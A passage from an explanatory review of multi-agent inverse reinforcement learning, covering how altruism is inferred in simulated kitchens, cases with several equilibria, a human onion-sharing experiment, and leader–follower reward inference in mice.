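They don't trace the cause, but this could happen if a method mistakes spite for taste. Chef 2 gains from cooking a soup and chef 1 doesn't, so with an altruism level of −0.25, chef 1 acts as if it loses 0.25 for each soup chef 2 cooks. An observer who mistook this for a taste would conclude that chef 1 dislikes having soup in the pot. An assistant that then took chef 2's place and tried to please chef 1 would cook less, leaving chef 1, who wants only to deliver soups, with fewer to deliver. Raising the assistant's altruism level would make it more consistent in avoiding cooking.

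Spite can reverse what a person seems to want. Suppose a cook and a colleague each value a finished soup at 1, but the cook has an altruism level of −2 towards the colleague. The cook's effective value for the soup is 1 − 2 = −1, so the cook blocks the pot. An assistant that replaced the colleague and acted on this value would also block the pot, even though the colleague is gone and the cook would now want the soup.

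A cook's kindness can mislead an assistant in a similar way. If a cook makes soup only because a colleague likes it, an assistant that replaces the colleague may keep making soup for the cook, who doesn't want any.

Learning from one pair doesn't always lead to this failure. PORP's altruism error with one pair was almost the same as MAMQL's, but Villin and Dimitrakakis report that its assistant still helped the chef more as its altruism level rose.

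### More than one equilibrium

Villin and Dimitrakakis treat the quantal response equilibrium as unique, although there were three in the example of the two friends at the park. They cite *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021) in support, but that paper proves uniqueness only for a class of competitive games. In these games, each player plays a separate one-shot game with each neighbour in a network, and some weighted sum of everyone's payoffs is always zero. The class includes a one-shot game between two players who both have an altruism level of −1, but not a team with a shared goal. McKelvey and Palfrey also prove a uniqueness result, but it is about which Nash equilibrium the players approach as the noise disappears.

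The number of equilibria at the park depends on the noise. Suppose the friends now gain 1 each for meeting, instead of 4. If one goes north with probability q, going north is worth q to the other and going south is worth 1 − q. In equilibrium, both go north with the same probability p, which satisfies

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − 1)))

Picking a gate at random, with p = ½, is always an equilibrium. Near that point, if one friend leans slightly towards the north gate, the other's best noisy response is to lean β/2 times as far. When β is below 2, the lean shrinks with each response, and p = ½ is the only equilibrium. When β is above 2, the lean grows, and there are two more equilibria. At β = 3, for example, both friends may favour the same gate, each going there 93% of the time.

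The game also fits the altruism model if the friends receive their reward in the next situation, after they have met. With γ = 0.9, the reward is then worth 0.9 when they choose, and the threshold rises to about 2.2.

Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, studied this pattern in coordination games generally. They showed that a small change in noise can make equilibria appear or vanish, and that the equilibrium the players reach can depend on history. In a simulated stag hunt, two learners began by hunting the stag together. A period of high noise moved them to the safer option, and they stayed there after the noise ended. An observer who assumed there was only one equilibrium would think their rewards had changed.

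It's unclear how close the experiments come to this range. Villin and Dimitrakakis set β to 0.1 in the random games and 0.05 in the kitchen. By their definition, higher values mean more precise play, so at 0.1 an agent would pick an action worth 1 more than the alternative only 52% of the time. But they also say that a prior concentrated on small values favours precise play, which would make β a measure of noise. If it is, the equivalent values under their definition would be 10 and 20, far above the threshold in the gate game.

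The identification argument doesn't rely on a unique equilibrium, so it holds even if different groups settle into different equilibria. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for noisy players doesn't rely on uniqueness for the same reason. The policy stability gap doesn't rely on it either. Only the researchers' argument for an approximation used with PORP's other gap relies on uniqueness.

DRP's results depend on which equilibrium it finds, because it computes only one for each candidate reward. Suppose each friend uses the north gate on 93% of visits, but for their true rewards DRP finds the equilibrium in which they choose at random. DRP then assigns a probability of 0.25 to both friends going north, although this happens on 86% of visits. Like MA-AIRL, it would fit the record better with rewards in which the friends like the north gate itself. In the experiments, the demonstrators' behaviour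 also came from computed equilibria, so this problem may not have shown up.

Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the kitchen assistant and the chef would still have to settle on one routine if several would work.

### Chefs who don't know each other

These tests used only simulated agents, which behaved according to the same model of altruism that the methods assume. Real cooks could break the model's other assumptions in ways that change the conclusions.

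New colleagues don't know what the others want. In the tidy kitchen, suppose A doesn't care about tidiness but C thinks A values it at 2. If C's own value is 1 and C's altruism level is 0.5, C will act as if a tidy kitchen were worth 2 with A and 1.5 with B, as before. An observer who knew A's and B's true values would conclude that C was spiteful, when C was being considerate but was wrong about what A wanted. Wu and colleagues' method for estimating what teammates believe about each other addresses this problem, but it doesn't separate altruism from individual rewards.

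People also treat some colleagues better than others. If C's altruism level can differ for each partner, every new partner adds one equation and one unknown, so changing partners no longer separates C's taste from C's feelings about the others. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest that later work could let altruism depend on what has happened so far. This would cover a cook who helps only those who have helped before, but the observer would have more to infer.

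### Sharing onions with a stranger

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used another version of *Overcooked* to study altruism in real people. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 110 who identified as Latino and 190 who identified as White. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino participants to share more.

Each participant ran one side of a kitchen and earned 10 points for every onion soup they delivered in a 60-second round. The player on the other side had to walk much further for onions and called for help when passing a small bridge between the two sides. The participant could put an onion on the bridge, but this left less time for their own soups. The other player was a computer program, but participants weren't told this. Participants' pay didn't depend on their score.

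In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The researchers then used IRL to learn one reward function for each group from 2,958 records of a player carrying an onion, 476 of which ended at the bridge. With the value of onions in the player's own pot set to 1, the other player having an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

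The difference persisted when AI agents used these reward functions in six new kitchen layouts. It also persisted in a game about donating money, after Oliveira and colleagues manually replaced "onion" with "resource". They didn't ask people to play the donation game, so the result shows what the learned weights imply, not whether Latino participants would donate more.

The experiment can't establish that the weight of 0.27 is an altruism level, though it looks like one. A participant might share an onion out of concern for the other player, out of a sense of fairness, or because using the bridge was fun. In the first round, everyone faced the same kind of partner with the same apparent need, so these motives would have produced the same behaviour. The method also learned a reward for a single player and had no separate term for what the other player wanted.

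A later round gives evidence against a fixed altruism level. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, where a randomly chosen half met a program that shared its onions. When they returned to the easier side, those who had received help roughly doubled their sharing, while the others shared about as much as before. A model with one fixed level per person could account for this only as a change in character.

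### What an average says about one person

Even if 0.27 measured the altruism of the Latino group, it would be a poor guide to any one member's altruism. The standard deviation of sharing was 0.28 among Latino participants and 0.21 among White participants, larger than the average in each group. The reported statistics imply that group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation between people, so knowing only someone's cultural group would hardly improve an assistant's prediction of how much they share.

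Women made up 52% of the Latino group and 78% of the White group, and men shared more than women. Oliveira and colleagues found that this gender difference in sharing was twice as large as the cultural difference. The cultural difference remained significant after they controlled for gender, age and political orientation, but some of the raw gap may reflect the makeup of the groups.

Pooling the records also hides differences between people. About one onion in six went to the bridge. Each person could have shared one in six of their onions, or one person in six could have shared every onion while the rest shared none. If the onions were otherwise alike, both cases would produce the same pooled records and the same learned reward. That reward would describe every member fairly well in the first case but nobody in the second.

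To learn about individuals, researchers would have to fit a reward to each participant and vary the partner, as Villin and Dimitrakakis propose. Computer-controlled partners make this easy. One partner might ask for onions, while another had plenty and ignored the bridge. A participant who kept putting onions on the bridge when paired with the second partner would probably be doing it for some reason other than helping.

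## Leaders and followers among foraging mice

The onion-sharing experiment did not show why anyone put an onion on the bridge. Animal experiments raise the same problem in a simpler setting, because the researchers choose the reward that the animals share. They still have to infer what else each animal values.

In *Asymmetric Social Representations in the Prefrontal Cortex for Cooperative Behavior*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of mice to forage together, rewarding them only if both went to the same reward zone. The pairs settled into stable roles of leader and follower, and these roles predicted how quickly they learned. The mice cooperated less well when the researchers disrupted the medial prefrontal cortex, particularly the follower's.

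The task resembles the problem of the two friends at the park, since neither mouse gains by arriving alone. The mice solve it if one chooses a zone and the other follows. Two mice that want exactly the same thing could divide the work this way, but a follower might also follow because it likes company.

### Inferring rewards without a simulator

In *MA-UITD*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for recordings like these. MA-AIRL has to run the game repeatedly while it learns, and MAMQL's published training procedure also generates new behaviour. That is impractical with mice because nobody has an accurate simulator of how they behave. MA-UITD uses only a fixed set of recordings and can handle continuous movement.

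The method assumes that an animal's reward depends only on the situation it arrives in:

r_i(s) = w_i · Φ(s)

Here Φ(s) is a list of features of situation s. A neural network learns these features, and both animals share them, but each animal i has its own list of weights, w_i. The assumption rules out the potential shaping in the café example, where the reward also depended on the place the person left.

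Suppose there are two features, being in the west zone and being close to the partner. From one starting position, the partner goes west 75% of the time. The expected feature values are then 1 and 0.75 for a mouse that goes west, and 0 and 0.25 for one that goes east. A mouse with weights of 2 and 0 values west at 2 and east at 0. A mouse with weights of 0 and 4 values them at 3 and 1. At β = 1, both mice go west 88% of the time. From another position, where the partner goes west only 25% of the time, the first mouse still goes west 88% of the time, but the second does so only 12% of the time. Changes in the partner's behaviour can therefore show whether a mouse prefers the west zone or being close to its partner, even if it always has the same partner.

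A real mouse's move also affects later situations, so the method estimates the discounted total of each feature that will follow a move. It trains these estimates to be consistent from one move to the next. Suppose a move brings the mouse next to its partner, which counts as 1, and the estimated total closeness from its next recorded move onwards is 5. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for the first move should be 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The recordings include the partner's moves, so fitting many such steps averages over the partner's behaviour without a separate model of it.

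The method also trains the weights and the estimates to explain the animal's choices. When the possible actions are few, it uses the noisy choice rule. A mouse can move in endless ways, so the method instead compares each recorded move with alternatives drawn from the same animal's moves at other moments, and learns to score the recorded move higher.

Because of this comparison, the scores reflect how much more common a move is in one situation than overall, so they can miss a preference that never varies. If a mouse turned left 80% of the time in every situation, 80% of the alternatives would be left turns too, and training would favour equal scores for left and right. But under the noisy rule at β = 1, left should score 1.39 higher than right.

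Zhang and colleagues assume that each animal's expectations about its partner match the partner's recorded behaviour, instead of imposing an equilibrium. They leave inferring those expectations to future work.

### Tests on games with known rewards

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents. In *Simple Spread*, two agents with a shared reward try to cover two landmarks. In *Simple Push*, one agent tries to reach a target and an opponent tries to stop it. They also used a version of *Gems* in which a private gem was worth 1 and a shared gem 6. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards when agents chose from a fixed list of actions.

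| Game and agent | MA-UITD | MA-AIRL | MAMQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread | 0.94 | 0.64 | −0.14 |
| Simple Push, agent seeking the target | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Simple Push, opponent | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Gems | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

In Simple Spread, MA-UITD inferred nearly identical rewards for the two agents, although the method did not require this. It also inferred that when one agent was close to a landmark, the other landmark became more attractive to its partner.

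Good imitation was again a poor guide to the quality of the inferred rewards. In Gems, the shared gem made up 50% of the gems collected in the demonstrations, 51% of those collected by MAMQL's agents and 45% of those collected by MA-UITD's. Yet MAMQL's inferred rewards were hardly correlated with the true ones.

The researchers gave every method the same information about each game. For Simple Spread, the reward network received the distances from the agents to the landmarks and between the two agents, which are natural measures of how well a team covers its landmarks. Someone studying mice has to guess which quantities matter.

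The results were weaker in the versions with continuous movement, which are closer to the mouse experiment. The correlation was 0.83 in Simple Spread and about 0.65 in Gems, but only 0.34 for the opponent in Simple Push. Zhang and colleagues did not run the other methods on these versions. In Gems, their agents earned 3.98 on average and the demonstrators 3.34, although they describe the returns as matching. The agents probably went for the shared gem more often than the demonstrators they were supposed to copy.

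### What the followers seemed to value

Zhang and colleagues let each mouse's reward depend only on its own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. Without this restriction, they explain, the reward could depend on anything in the task, and the recordings would rule out few possibilities.

The leader's inferred reward depended mostly on its own position, while the follower's depended less on position and more on closeness to the leader. In five pairs, followers valued being near their partner more than leaders did (p = 0.026). The researchers interpret this to mean that the leader pursues places and the follower is motivated to stay near the leader.

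Five pairs is a small sample. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 1.8 times the measured difference. The p-value also depends on the differences being normally distributed. A test that used only the direction of each difference could not have given a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five differences had been in the same direction. The test compared the animals at a single distance, 0.07 on the paper's scale, so the result could depend on that choice.

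A larger sample would not settle what the difference means. Because a follower goes where the other mouse goes, a model that can explain movement only by rewards for places and for closeness will tend to assign the follower a larger reward for closeness, whatever its reason for following.

The leader's low value for closeness is even harder to interpret. Suppose both mice value closeness at 4, and the follower joins the leader 90% of the time, whichever zone the leader chooses. The leader can then expect 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from closeness in either zone, so its choice of zone gives no evidence that it values closeness. MA-UITD also penalises large weights, which pushes a weight towards zero when it doesn't help to explain the behaviour. Two equally sociable mice could therefore appear to have different values merely because one leads.

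The leader's other behaviour, such as waiting for its partner, might reveal more. *A new paradigm of learned cooperation reveals extensive social coordination* (2023) reports that mice in a lever-pressing task often waited until their partner had also reached the levers. But the task rewarded joint action, so waiting was also useful.

### A payoff the model cannot represent

The experimenters know exactly what the task rewards, but the reward model used for the mice cannot represent it. The model adds separate terms for a mouse's own position, its partner's position and the distance between them. The mice get a reward only when they are both in a zone and together, and no such sum equals 1 in that case and 0 in all others.

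The table shows the closest sum for four situations, weighted equally. The sum adds 0.5 when the mice are close and 0.5 when both are in zones, and subtracts 0.25 in every situation.

| Where the mice are | What the task pays | Closest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Together in one zone | 1 | 0.75 |
| In different zones | 0 | 0.25 |
| Together outside the zones | 0 | 0.25 |
| Apart outside the zones | 0 | −0.25 |

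So a mouse that wanted only the task's reward would appear to enjoy company even away from the zones. MA-UITD fits choices rather than payoffs, so it would not produce exactly these numbers, but it has the same restriction.

In principle, IRL can distinguish a means from an end. If the model included the payoff, it could explain a follower's approach by the reward the follower expected later, without assigning closeness a reward of its own. Zhang and colleagues could test this explanation on their existing recordings by adding a feature for both mice being in the same zone. If followers still had a higher weight for closeness, the simplest alternative explanation would be much less plausible.

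The model also leaves out the partner's direction of movement. It describes a situation only by the positions of the two animals' necks, although a follower can presumably see where the leader is heading. If the leader turns east and the follower changes course in anticipation of where it will go, the model can't represent that prediction and may attribute the change to a liking for closeness.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can explain the same behaviour, and they look for a compatible one without claiming it is the true one. This is reasonable for describing how leaders and followers differ. Saying that the follower is motivated to stay close is a stronger claim, because a compatible reward may assign value to something the mouse does only as a means to another end.

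### Evidence from brains and from other tasks

Cheng and colleagues found that activity in the medial prefrontal cortex encoded a map of how valuable the partner's position was to the mouse, and that this map differed between leaders and followers. They could also decode inferred value functions from the same region. This is good evidence that mice keep track of their partners when deciding where to go, but not that they want to be near them. The value of a position includes the reward a mouse expects to collect afterwards, so a partner standing in a reward zone would be valuable even to a mouse that cared only about the payoff.

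Yusi Chen, Yuan Cheng and colleagues presented a related method in *Unveiling the latent dynamics in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning* (2024), revised in 2026 as *Unveiling value functions in social cognition with multi-agent inverse reinforcement learning*. The method infers both what each agent values and what it expects of the other, whereas MA-UITD takes those expectations from the partner's recorded behaviour. In a simulated foraging task, it recovered both the true value function and the agents' beliefs about each other's strategies. In non-cooperative tasks, the inferred beliefs can themselves be informative. For example, the predictions that monkeys appeared to make about each other correlated with their social rank.

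The researchers also applied this method to people cooperating in a hallway task, and the inferred maps of their goals changed as they became more proficient. The maps probably reflected both what people wanted and what they had learned about how to succeed, since practice would be unlikely to change their goals. The maps for the mice mixed means and ends in the same way. Chen, Cheng and Herbert Zheng Wu worked on this method, the original mouse experiment and MA-UITD, so the three studies are not independent evidence.

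Other rodent experiments give mixed evidence about why animals stay close. In the lever-pressing task, mice that had to cooperate made more social contact than mice that didn't, which suggests that they came close partly in order to cooperate, although pressing levers at the same time also brings animals together. *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies* (2026) labelled whichever rat reached a reward well first as the leader for that event, and found that the rats took turns. A fixed taste for closeness in one rat of each pair would not explain this turn-taking.

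However, *Dominance hierarchy regulates social behavior during spatial movement* found that littermates changed how mice moved even after the mice had learned an efficient way to reach food. Dominant mice adjusted most to their companions and did not act as leaders. Companions can therefore affect movement for reasons other than finding the food, though the reason could be competition or affection.

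### Experiments that could separate the two

The most direct test is to change the reward for being close. Suppose a follower joins its leader in one of two zones 88% of the time. At β = 1, this means that joining is worth 2 more to the follower than going to the other zone. The follower may value the task's reward, closeness or both. The table shows how often it would join the leader if the experimenters changed the reward rule and the mouse understood the change.

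| What the follower values | Reward only if together | Reward in either zone, together or not | Reward only if apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward at 2, closeness at 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| The reward at 1, closeness at 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| The reward at 0, closeness at 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Rewarding each mouse in either zone is a better test than stopping the rewards, because a mouse that is no longer rewarded may simply stop trying. The experimenters would have to give the mice time to learn the new rule, since a follower that hadn't noticed the change would keep following and appear to value closeness.

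Mice might also keep following because they have come to value closeness itself, which began as a means to a reward. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that conditioned reinforcement, in which something that regularly accompanies a reward becomes rewarding itself, helps to determine what an agent values. After many sessions in which closeness came before a reward, a follower might want to be close even when no reward followed. Researchers could look for this by measuring how close the mice stayed to each other before training, and again over many sessions after the rule changed. A preference for closeness that was absent before training and outlasted the rule change would probably be an acquired value, although it could also be a habit.

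Villin and Dimitrakakis used varied groups to separate individual rewards from altruism. Among the mice, though, a new partner leaves the task's rule unchanged, so a mouse that follows only for the payoff may follow the newcomer too. Pairing two followers would be more informative. If both mainly wanted company, they might stay together and seldom reach a zone. If they had followed as part of a division of labour, one of them should start to lead, and a reward inferred from its behaviour with its old partner would predict its new behaviour badly.

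Kietzman, Cauchon and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation recruits corticolimbic projections and induces synaptic change in rats*, found that cooperation for a joint reward depended on whether the rats knew each other and could see each other. A rat may like a familiar partner more, or may just find its movements easier to predict. To separate these explanations, experimenters could use a light to show which zone would deliver the reward, so that a mouse no longer had to watch its partner to find it. A follower that then took the direct route to the zone had been using its partner as a guide, while one that still made a detour to travel beside the leader would be giving up time for company.
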